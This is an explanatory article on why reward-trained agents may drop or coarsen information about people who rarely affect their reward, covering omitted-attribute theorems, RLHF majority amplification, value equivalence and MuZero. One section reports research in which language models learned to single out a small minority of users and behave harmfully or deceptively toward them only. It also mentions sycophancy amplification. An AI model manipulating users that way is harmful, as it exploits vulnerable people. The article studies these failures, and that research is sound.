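# Why capable agents stop modeling stakeholders who rarely affect their reward

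## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, the agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number that measures how well things went, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make high numbers more likely. The designer chooses what goes into this number, and some of the people affected by the agent's actions will barely figure in it. The claim that capable agents stop modeling stakeholders who rarely affect their reward is a conjecture that, as training goes on, information about these people disappears from the agent's internal model of the world, becomes less precise, or stops affecting its choices.

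### Agent, reward and world model

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, describes the basic loop. The agent receives an observation, updates an internal state and passes that state to its policy, the rule that selects an action. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a value to taking action a in state s. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + …], usually with later rewards given somewhat less weight. The training signal is the data used to update the parameters, whether rewards, ratings or labels. For chatbots, this signal often comes from a network that has learned to score answers from human comparisons.

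A world model is the agent's knowledge of how the environment changes after each action. Some agents have a separate network that predicts those changes. Others have no such network, and any knowledge of this kind is implicit in the policy. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment, only what helps with prediction or decisions. A representation is the information in a network's activations, the numbers its units compute while processing an input. Zhu calls a representation control-sufficient if an agent using it alone can do as well as one with the full history of observations and actions. Whether a representation is control-sufficient depends on the reward.

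In the claim about agents, a stakeholder, or party, is anyone whose interests the agent's actions affect, whether or not the reward reflects that effect. The term comes from management theory. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Freeman's 1984 definition, which covers anyone who can affect an organization's pursuit of its objectives or is affected by it. The claim needs the "affected" half of this definition. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) also gives a narrower definition, which includes only those whose support the organization needs to exist and would leave out most of the people the claim is about.

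### A dispatch agent

Suppose a delivery firm trains an agent to assign orders to couriers and choose their routes. Customers rate every order from one to five stars, and these ratings make up most of the reward. Couriers give no ratings, but when they quit, deliveries slow down and ratings fall, so their interests affect the reward late, through turnover. People who live along the routes are exposed to engine noise at midnight and scooters on the sidewalk. Their complaints also count toward the reward, but one reaches the firm only about once in 1,000 deliveries.

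*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes a similar real system, which the food-delivery company DoorDash tested across about 4,000 regions. Every 20 seconds, it picks one of five multipliers for each store, which shift the assignment software toward speed or toward giving one courier several orders at once. The reward penalizes two quantities, averaged over a region's deliveries: the time from order to drop-off, and the courier's active time beyond the direct trip. The reward has no separate term for merchants, though a slow kitchen can lengthen both times. It has no term for residents either, and none of the system's three inputs (outstanding orders, courier supply and courier waiting time) describes them. The paper's impact statement names customers, merchants and couriers. An agent that controls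 only these multipliers may have little effect on anyone's sleep, which is why the firm in the example lets its agent choose routes as well.

### How often and how much

"Rarely affects the reward" covers very different situations. If the firm logs complaints but keeps them out of the reward, residents never affect it. If each counted complaint subtracts 5 points, as much as a perfect rating adds, complaints lower the reward by an average of 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 points per delivery, which is hard to detect among ratings that vary by whole stars. But a complaint might instead put the firm's city permit at risk, and the firm might subtract 1,000 points for it. At the same complaint rate, the average loss is then 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 point per delivery, as if every customer had taken off a star.

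These figures measure how much an agent loses by ignoring residents. Reward relevance is slightly different because it measures how much expected reward changes when the agent knows more about a party. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal basis for it when the agent makes a single decision. The paper calls an observation material if losing access to it lowers the best expected utility the agent can attain. For something the agent does not observe, the test is whether gaining access would raise that utility. The relevance of a fact X is then V\*(with X) − V\*(without X), where V\* is the expected reward of the best policy.

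These invented numbers show how far cost and relevance can diverge. Suppose one delivery in 100 passes the window of someone trying to sleep, and one in ten of those leads to a counted complaint. The agent can prevent the complaint by telling the courier to walk the last stretch, but it then loses 0.1 points in customer ratings.

| Penalty per complaint | Best policy without knowing who is asleep | Loss per delivery | Loss if the agent knows | Value of knowing |
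|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Ignore residents | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 points | Every courier always walks | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.099 |

With the heavy penalty, the blanket rule already recovers 0.9 of the 1 point at stake, and knowing which residents are asleep adds less than 0.1. So a party can have a large effect on the reward even when knowing most of the details about that party adds little to it.

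If a piece of information has zero value to an agent, at least one optimal policy ignores it. Other optimal policies may still respond to it, and Everitt and colleagues use the term "response incentive" only when every optimal policy responds.

### What can become of a party inside the agent

A party about whom the agent could in principle have information may be in any of four states.

| State | What the representation holds | The dispatch agent at midnight |
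|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Nothing from which one could recover facts about the party | A street of sleepers and an empty industrial road produce the same activations |
| Coarsened | The party, with fewer distinctions than its interests require | The street is a "slow zone", the same at noon and at midnight |
| Kept but unused | Recoverable information without influence on choices | The activations differ between the two streets, and the couriers ride past both |
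| Kept and used | Information that influences choices | Couriers walk where people are asleep |

Coarsening can look innocent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for one manager. The assistant can get in the way of the manager's colleagues without representing that it is doing so, since it may treat their lost flexibility as part of the environment.

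An agent that has stopped modeling residents and one that holds unused information about them may send couriers down the same street, so behavior alone often cannot distinguish them. Researchers therefore use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a named property from a network's activations. For the dispatch agent, one would record activations on a few thousand deliveries, label each delivery by whether anyone nearby was asleep, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks from within, describes a useful control in which the same probe is trained on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels reveals little about the network.

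Even a sound positive result shows only that the information is present. A negative result is harder to interpret because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives this caution about linear probes, the simplest and most common kind. Saying that information was "dropped" is a claim about the representation, and a failed probe is some evidence for that claim but not proof.

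To test whether the agent uses the information, one can erase the activation direction that the probe reads, or copy activations from one delivery into another, and see whether the agent's choice of route changes. If the route stays the same, the agent may still hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues warn.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a clear example of information that a network keeps but does not use. They trained an image network to count black shapes on a grid. In the last layers, probes could read the count from the patches that contained shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those patches' activations between images left the network's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but swaps changed the answer.

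### Stopping, and never having started

The word "stop" implies that the agent once represented the stakeholder. An agent whose inputs and reward never contained information about residents, for example, cannot have stopped representing them. It needs a different remedy from an agent that learned about residents early and later lost that knowledge.

Networks do lose features during training. A feature is a pattern that the network encodes as a direction in its activations. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares snapshots of a language model during training and reports that some low-level features fade while detectors for grammatical categories emerge and strengthen. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn one task after another and describes two kinds of loss. In the first, a feature comes to overlap with others, fades or vanishes.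 In the second, the feature survives intact but later layers no longer read it correctly, and realigning those layers repairs the loss. Only the first kind leads toward coarsening and dropping, because a misread feature is still in the network.

In their simplified model, a feature that never becomes active in the new task receives no gradient, the error signal that drives updates, so it stays as it was. With weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks parameters, the feature fades anyway. A long stretch without any sign of residents therefore need not erase what the dispatch agent had learned about them, though that depends partly on how the firm trains it.

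### Modeling is not caring

An agent models a party when it holds information about that party. It cares about the party, in the thin sense that applies to an agent, when it chooses in ways that give the party's interests positive weight. The two don't always go together. A swindler, for example, knows what the victim fears, whom the victim trusts and how much money is in the account, but doesn't care about the victim.

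Psychologists similarly distinguish cognitive empathy, which is representing another person's state accurately, from affective empathy, which is responding to it with a corresponding feeling. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) cites a 2005 review by Blair, in which people with psychopathic traits showed a blunted response to distress but could still represent what others felt. However, *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses that found deficits in both kinds of empathy, with slightly larger deficits in affective empathy.

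Reward training can produce the swindler's combination without any psychology. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes language models trained on user ratings in a therapy-like setting where as few as 2% of users would reward harmful answers. The models learned to identify this small minority from cues in the conversation and to behave harmfully only toward them, because telling them apart increased the models' reward.

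The dispatch agent could likewise learn which residents never complain and send the noisy couriers past their windows. It would be using its model of those residents, but they would be worse off than if it had never modeled them. Keeping a party in the model is at most a precondition for deliberately taking that party's interests into account.

### The argument in five premises

The case for the claim runs as follows.

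1. The reward carries little about the party. Residents may hear every delivery, but the firm counts one complaint per 1,000.
2. Dropping what the reward does not depend on costs the agent nothing. Some methods even aim for this and learn a model that need only yield correct values for chosen policies.
3. Broad competence does not require accurate knowledge of rare events. An agent can dispatch well in most streets at most hours and be wrong about a few.
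4. Limited capacity goes to what pays. A network has finitely many parameters and dimensions, and although it can store overlapping features, the overlap brings interference.
5. Finite training gives rare parties few updates. A million deliveries contain a million ratings and about 1,000 counted complaints, whatever a complaint costs.

Each premise explains something different. An agent that loses no reward by ceasing to model a party could do so, but its limited capacity is what gives it a reason to. Scarce updates may keep the agent from learning about residents in the first place, even when the penalty is 1,000 points and not knowing about them greatly reduces its reward. The premise about competence is meant to explain why the agent's success elsewhere would not force it to learn about them.

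### What "capable" could mean

The word "capable" has at least three readings, and much depends on which one is meant. In the narrowest, a capable agent earns high reward on the task it trained for. The dispatch agent is capable in this sense if its ratings are near the best attainable. When the penalty is light, it can get such ratings without knowing anything about residents.

An agent may instead be able to pursue many goals. Zhu defines a generalist agent's objective as high expected reward averaged over environments e and tasks g, and the policy takes both the task and the history as inputs. Such a dispatch agent might have to deliver fast today and deliver without waking anyone tomorrow. Information that is worthless for one task can be essential for another, so whether information is irrelevant depends on which tasks are included and how much each contributes to the average.

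People also call a system capable because it is large, with more parameters, data and computation. Size affects the premises about capacity and updates. A bigger network has more capacity to model residents. If one million deliveries contain 1,000 complaints, ten million contain about 10,000, but complaints remain the same small share of what the agent learns from.

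## How a reward leaves people out or averages them away

The first premise is that the reward carries little information about the party. The designer may have left the party's interests out of the reward, or the reward may average the party's judgments with those of people who want something else.

### Interests missing from the reward

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies omission with a simple model. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about, and the person's utility rises with each one. The agent maximizes a proxy for this utility that depends on only some of the attributes. Each attribute i has a minimum, bᵢ, and a state s is feasible only if a constraint function C satisfies C(s) ≤ 0. C strictly increases in every attribute, so raising any attribute uses up part of a shared budget.

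Their Theorem 1 covers any continuous proxy that strictly increases in the attributes it includes. If the agent's optimization converges to a state s\*, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Suppose a missing attribute k were still above its minimum at s\*. Lowering k a little wouldn't change the proxy, but it would reduce C and free some of the budget. Using that budget to raise an attribute in the proxy would increase the proxy. So s\* would not be the best state for the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the agent optimizes fully.

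Suppose the delivery firm logs residents' complaints but keeps them out of the reward. Speed and quiet compete for the couriers' time, so speed + quiet ≤ 10, and neither can fall below zero. An agent rewarded only for speed ends at speed 10 and quiet 0, because at quiet 1 it could still increase its reward by sending one more scooter past a bedroom window.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total utility of 20. A recommender that maximizes only ad revenue plus engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

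Theorem 1 does not imply a disaster, because an attribute's minimum may be tolerable. For residents, the minimum could be as mild as one scooter a night or as severe as no sleep at all. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough.

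### When interests do not compete

The proof works only if lowering an attribute missing from the reward frees something the agent can use to raise the attributes it is rewarded for. Suppose the main road is as fast as the street with the bedrooms. Speed and quiet then have separate limits, say 5 each, and reducing quiet does not increase speed. C no longer strictly increases in every attribute, so the theorem does not apply. The agent has no incentive to reduce quiet for residents, but it has no incentive to preserve it either, because it can reach maximum speed at any level of quiet. Residents may even benefit by accident if electric scooters are both faster and quieter, since an agent that maximizes speed will choose them.

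The couriers are a mixed case, since their interests affect the reward through turnover. If shifts get hard enough, so many couriers quit that the firm delivers less, which gives the agent a reason to stop making shifts harder. Shifts at that point may still be much harder than the couriers would choose for themselves.

The theorem also assumes that the reward omits the attribute entirely. Once the reward subtracts 5 points for each complaint, residents' quiet has a small weight in the proxy, and the agent trades it against speed at that rate.

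Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the agent as a black box, so their result describes what happens to people, not what the agent represents. The dispatch agent could reduce quiet to its minimum whether it had no information about residents or a detailed map of who is asleep. In one of their remedies, the agent holds every missing attribute at its starting value, so that gains in a suitably chosen proxy are also gains in utility. To do this deliberately, the agent would have to keep track of, and so represent, the attributes its reward omits.

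### How RLHF turns many raters into one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots, and it brings in averaging. It usually has four steps.

1. Developers train a language model to imitate answers written by people. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count this as the first stage of the process.
2. The model writes several answers to a prompt x, and a human rater picks the better of two. Each record contains the prompt, the chosen answer y and the rejected answer y′.
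3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r(x, y). Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A gap of zero means even odds, and a large positive gap means that nearly everyone prefers y.
4. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high scores. It maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref, which is the model from the first step. A smaller β lets the policy move further.

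A standard reward model receives the prompt and the answer but not the identity of the rater. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. The reward model gets contradictory labels for similar pairs and learns the single score gap that best fits the 60/40 split, even if no rater is close to indifferent.

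Such a model produces a gap of zero both when nobody minds either way and when half of the people strongly want one answer and half strongly want the other. Gârbacea adds that the model cannot distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. Taken literally, this is too strong, because unanimity produces a large gap and an even split produces none.

### From a 60% majority to 98% of outputs

Training the policy on these scores makes the imbalance much larger. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this for a prompt with two possible answers.

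Let a share p of raters prefer y, and let d be the score gap r(y) − r(y′). The reward model chooses d to maximize the average log-likelihood of the raters' choices:

p log σ(d) + (1 − p) log σ(−d)

The maximum is where σ(d) = p, which means eᵈ = p/(1 − p), so the scores reproduce the raters' odds exactly.

The best policy for the final step has a known form: π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Dividing the expression for y by the one for y′ gives

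π(y)/π(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

If the reference policy is uniform, the first factor is 1. With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so an answer that 60% of raters prefer makes up about 98% of outputs. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

| Share of raters who prefer the answer | Share of outputs at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
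|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

With no KL penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, a result that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls "preference collapse".

The formula gives the optimum for a particular reference policy, and real training may not reach it. In the 60/40 case, the two answers end up equally likely if the reference policy already gives the minority's answer 58 times as often as the majority's. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly finds that training barely amplifies a behavior when the base model is already confident about how to answer. Developers also limit collapse by using strong KL penalties, stopping training early, and adding randomness when the model generates text. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement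 Learning* (2026) lists these measures but reports that collapse persists even with careful tuning.

Raters can also split because some of them make mistakes, not because their preferences conflict. They disagree on 37% of comparisons in the HH-RLHF dataset that Slocum and colleagues use, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be random error. If the 40% in the minority misread the answers, amplifying the majority removes noise, much as a majority vote does. The data often can't show whether a split comes from error or conflict. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studies labels for hateful and offensive posts, has only three annotators per post and acknowledges that a 2–1 split could come from one person's mistake. It presents the extension of its findings to RLHF as a hypothesis.

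Forced choices can also exaggerate disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), annotators could accept more than one response, and on 79.4% of 107 prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two-thirds or more of the annotators. If the 40% in the minority would have been content with either answer, they lose little from getting the majority's answer 98% of the time.

### Conflict and rarity

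Averaging reduces a group's influence when the group wants something different from the majority, even if the group isn't rare. A group that makes up 40% of raters loses influence because it wants something the other 60% do not, whereas averaging doesn't harm a rare party that wants exactly what everyone else wants.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of conflicting preferences by simulating 60 raters who made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. One group favored concise answers, another detailed answers and a third technical, formal ones. Raters followed their group's preference 80–85% of the time. A single reward model trained on the pooled comparisons predicted the choices of held-out raters with 40.3%, 41.2% and 56.2% accuracy, depending on the group. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was wrong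 more often than right for two of the groups.

The paper calls the best-served group the "majority" and the others "minorities", but each had 20 raters. The gap therefore cannot come from differences in group size. Training separate reward models on three clusters of raters raised the accuracies to between 63.5% and 73.1%, which also points to conflict as the problem. (MaxMin-RLHF, another proposed remedy, trains for the worst-served group.)

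The experiment is small. Holding out a quarter of the raters left roughly 80 test comparisons per group, and the 15.9-point gap is only about twice its standard error. The reward model was a logistic regression, and nobody trained a policy on its scores.

Conflict and rarity can be separated more directly in data from real people. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms, most of them designed to predict how a particular annotator would rate a text, on 46 datasets of text ratings. For each annotator, they measured how often others gave a different rating and how many texts the annotator had skipped. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement was associated with a 0.025 increase in prediction error, where 1 is the square of the full rating scale. The increase for skipped texts was only 0.001 per standard deviation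 and was not statistically significant.

People with unusual opinions were therefore harder to predict, but people who contributed little data were not detectably harder to predict. The study is correlational, and some of those who disagreed most may have been careless, which would make them hard for any algorithm to predict. An annotator who rates few texts also differs from a member of a rare group. An algorithm can fill in the annotator's missing ratings from those of many like-minded people, but it has few similar people to learn from when a small group has distinct tastes.

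Average accuracy can hide this difficulty. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a system that simulates individual evaluators from examples of their own judgments. The paper separately examines the items on which a person disagrees with the consensus, where any method that predicts the consensus scores zero by definition. Overall, the system picked up some individual signal but did only about as well as always guessing the person's most frequent label.

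### When context protects a rare party

The reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so the p in the formula is the share of raters who prefer an answer in that context. A party that is a tiny minority overall can be the majority in the situations that affect it, which is a serious objection to the idea that rare parties are outvoted.

Suppose the delivery firm trains a reward model on 10,000 comparisons between a fast, noisy route and a slower, quiet one. In 9,900 of them, nobody is asleep nearby, and raters choose the fast route 90% of the time. The other 100 concern streets where people are sleeping. Residents rate these and choose the quiet route 90% of the time. Overall, 89.2% of the choices favor the fast route. A reward model that cannot tell the streets apart will favor the fast route everywhere.

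Being rare is not enough to make a party disappear from the reward. If the input includes the hour and the type of street, the reward model can learn a different score gap for streets where residents are asleep. At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference policy, the odds in favor of the quiet route on those streets become 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1, because the same exponent that works against a minority now favors the residents.

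This protection works only if the input reveals the relevant context and the reward model learns the exception instead of applying the rule that works in the other 9,900 cases. The party's preference must also prevail among the people who rate in that context. If customers also rate the midnight deliveries, and outnumber the residents who do, the fast route may score higher there too.

Evidence on whether reward models learn such exceptions is not encouraging. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets each of PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets in which real users compare chatbot answers. This let them measure how well the model predicted choices inside and outside its training data.

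On the Community Alignment dataset, the reward models could fit the choices of users with at most a secondary education during training, but performed much worse on unseen comparisons from them. These users did not differ from the others in English proficiency or topics. However, almost all of them came from a second recruitment wave meant to include more people with less education, so the study can't separate the effect of education from that of recruitment.

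The same models relied heavily on simple cues. On unseen comparisons they favored longer answers and answers that complied with the request, even where this was inappropriate, and they had to memorize the cases where a person preferred a brief answer. The main experiments used a one-billion-parameter language model, but a reduced version of the experiments with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

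Telling a reward model whose opinion to follow may not help either. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven open-source reward models with the survey answers of 60 demographic groups. The models largely matched the same groups' opinions best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Elle found no evidence that adding context about a target group to the prompt steered the scores toward that group. These models date from 2023 and were not built for such steering, so the result shows that reward models don't have this ability by default, but training might still produce it.

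### What the comparisons never ask

Sometimes the data leave out relevant context. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed open-ended answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Nearly half of respondents (49%) asked for truthfulness, but fewer than a quarter asked for any other given value. Many also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. A choice between two finished answers does not record that distinction, so a reward model may learn that people dislike something they only wanted to be optional.

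It also matters who makes the comparisons. Sahoo and colleagues describe typical pools of around 1,000 annotators, selected for similar backgrounds because agreement makes the data less noisy. A resident who neither uses the delivery app nor works as a rater contributes no comparisons, so the reward again omits them.

Even a representative group of raters cannot express a preference if the candidate answers don't differ on it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the values they preferred in chatbot answers varied widely, far more than the answers of 21 language models did. When the researchers sampled four answers to a prompt in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across models. Asking a model to write four answers that "represent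 diverse values" raised this to 60%, and standard training methods then learned such preferences much better. In the delivery firm's case, if both routes in every comparison pass the same bedrooms, even a panel of only residents could not teach the reward model that they want quiet.

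## Models that keep only what predicts reward

The second premise is that an agent loses nothing by dropping information that does not affect its reward. Reinforcement learning formalizes this idea as value equivalence. Some researchers pursue it deliberately, because a model that leaves things out can be smaller and easier to learn.

### When two models are equally good for planning

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a model as a pair (r, p). Here r is the reward function, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. An agent can plan with such a model by means of Bellman updates. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state, such as a guess at future reward. The update replaces v(s) with the reward expected now plus the discounted guess for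 the next state:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

The action a comes from the policy, s′ comes from the model, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Repeating the update many times produces v_π, the expected discounted reward from each state under π.

A different model has its own update, T̃_π. The two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

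T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

The condition compares only the results of the updates, so a model can be wrong about anything that leaves those results unchanged.

### Merging two states

Suppose a courier making a delivery can be in four states: at the depot, in a street where a resident is asleep, in the same street with the resident awake, or finished. A courier who leaves the depot finds the resident asleep 1% of the time. In the street, the agent tells the courier to ride, which earns 5 points, or to walk, which is slower and earns 4.9. Let γ be 0.9.

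If couriers always ride, both street states have a value of 5 and the depot has a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If they always walk, both street states have a value of 4.9 and the depot has a value of 4.41. In a simpler model, the resident is always awake, so the update at the depot is 0.9 × v(awake) instead of the correct 0.9 × [0.01 × v(asleep) + 0.99 × v(awake)]. The two updates are equal whenever v(asleep) = v(awake), which is true under both policies. The agent can therefore merge the two street states without changing any value.

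This equivalence depends on which policies are in Π. A policy of riding past sleepers and walking past everyone else would give the street states values of 5 and 4.9, so the simpler model would no longer be equivalent. But an agent that has merged the states cannot follow such a policy, and it has no reason to, since riding earns more in both.

### Adding a rare penalty

Suppose, as before, that one in ten rides past a sleeper leads to a counted complaint, which costs 5 points. Riding past a sleeper then earns 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4.5 on average. If couriers always ride, the true value of the depot is 0.9 × (0.01 × 4.5 + 0.99 × 5) = 4.4955, but the simpler model still gives 4.5. Assigning the merged street state the average reward of 4.995 would correct the depot's value, but the updates in the street itself would be wrong. Exact equivalence therefore rules out the merger, however rare the complaints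 are.

Trained models are never exact, so in practice a lot depends on how much error is tolerated. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) proves that an agent can merge states and still act nearly optimally if each action's optimal value differs by at most a small ε between them. The optimal value of an action is the expected reward from taking it and acting as well as possible afterward. In the example, riding is worth 4.5 in one state and 5 in the other, so the agent can merge them if ε is at least 0.5.

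That tolerance applies to each state separately, so it protects rare states as much as common ones, while an average over deliveries protects them less. With the light penalty, an agent that merges the states can't tell who is asleep, but it loses an average of only 0.004 points per delivery.

| Penalty per complaint | Difference in value between the states when riding | Average reward lost by merging | Added squared error in predicted reward if couriers always ride |
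|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 points | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 points | 100 | 0.099 | 99 |

The last column gives the error that a network adds by making one prediction for both states. With the heavy penalty, merging the states reduces reward only slightly because every courier can walk. But as long as some couriers still ride past sleepers, training a network to predict reward strongly pushes it to separate the states. Once all couriers walk, both states yield a reward of 4.9, and new data don't show the difference between them.

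(*Rate-distortion* versions of value equivalence, such as the one in *Deciding What to Model* (2022), trade this kind of error against the amount of information the agent has to store.)

### The choice of tasks

Adding policies and functions leaves fewer models equivalent to the true one. Grimm and colleagues prove that if Π contains all policies and V contains all functions of the state, only the true model is left. In the four-state example, a single function v, equal to 1 when the resident is asleep and 0 otherwise, is enough to reveal the merger. Leaving the depot earns no reward, so the correct update there is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, but the simpler model gives 0. A finite number of tests can identify the true model. With two actions and four states, two suitably chosen policies and four independent functions are enough.

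"All functions" is a much stronger requirement than "all value functions", because a value function has to give the rewards that some policy would earn. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) considers only value functions and shows that many models can remain even if Π contains every policy. Planning with any of these models still produces an optimal policy. If a feature makes no difference to the value of any policy in Π, the model can be completely wrong about how that feature changes. The paper's example is the background of an image.

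What an agent can safely drop therefore depends on the tasks its model has to serve. A function that is 1 when the resident is asleep is useless for forecasting star ratings, but it would be a natural measure of success if the firm also asked the agent to let people sleep. (Theorems about general agents concern how much an agent must know to succeed at many goals.)

### How MuZero learns without predicting observations

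The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It has three parts. A representation function turns past observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function predicts a policy and a value from each hidden state. MuZero chooses a move by searching through possible futures using only these hidden states.

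During training, the model starts from a recorded position and runs forward for five steps, using the actions that the agent actually took. At each step, training compares three predictions with their targets:

- the reward with the reward that the agent received;
- the value with the final result in board games, or in Atari games with the next several rewards plus an estimate of the rest;
- the policy with the share of the search devoted to each action.

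The loss sums these three errors over all the steps and adds a penalty for large parameters. It has no term for the next observation, so the hidden state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, which had access to the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. The 2021 paper by Grimm and colleagues shows that, under mild assumptions, minimizing MuZero's loss also minimizes an upper bound on the error in value equivalence.

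A dispatch agent that learned this way would predict ratings, penalties and its own instructions. If the firm logged residents' complaints but didn't count them toward the agent's reward, the residents' sleep would affect none of these targets.

### MuZero's model on unfamiliar policies

MuZero is trained for value equivalence but may not achieve it. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this on three small games: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Atari Breakout. Both MuZero and the test are now older work, but the test still helps show what such training can miss.

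The researchers listed every possible sequence of the next four actions, or eight in Cart Pole, from states the agents had reached. They then compared the reward the model predicted for each sequence with the reward the game would give. The errors were larger for sequences that were less likely under the agent's own policy. Even for that policy, the errors grew as the model predicted further ahead.

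This also limited planning. MuZero normally uses its learned policy to steer the search toward promising actions. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and estimated outcomes by random play inside the model, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and did poorly in Cart Pole. The learned policy had apparently kept the search near familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave inaccurate evaluations of the better policies the same agents learned later.

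Residents are at risk because an agent may be wrong about the alternatives that would help them. If couriers have always ridden through a street, the model has little evidence about what happens when they walk. Conversely, after everyone has walked for a long time under the 1,000-point penalty, the model may have little recent evidence that riding wakes people, and a search could rate riding too highly.

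### Good results with a poor model

More recent work also shows that an agent's success is weak evidence of how accurate its model is overall. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) uses a grid where an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter for the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six do not, such as a color and the positions of two distracting objects. The researchers added noise to the predictions of otherwise perfect models. The agent reached the goal 97% of the time when only the irrelevant numbers were noisy, but only 37% of the time when most of the noise was in the relevant numbers, although the two models' total prediction errors were within 1% of each other.

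Part of this result is built in, because the planner uses only the six relevant numbers. The more informative test changed the task so that the color determined which of two goals was safe, and reaching the other ended the attempt with a penalty. A model with noise in the color had done as well as any other on the original task, but on the new one success fell from 97% to 82%. Noise in a number that was still irrelevant did no harm. The time of day could play the same role as the color for the dispatch agent, since it might have little effect on delivery speed but a large effect on whether people are asleep.

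In the same study, one network failed to model something the agent needed for its reward. The network learned from 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. When the agent did pick it up, the network predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", where 1 was correct and the door needed at least 0.5. The planner therefore treated the goal as unreachable, and the agent never succeeded. The network's total error was no larger than that of some models that succeeded 97% of the time, so average error would not have revealed the problem.

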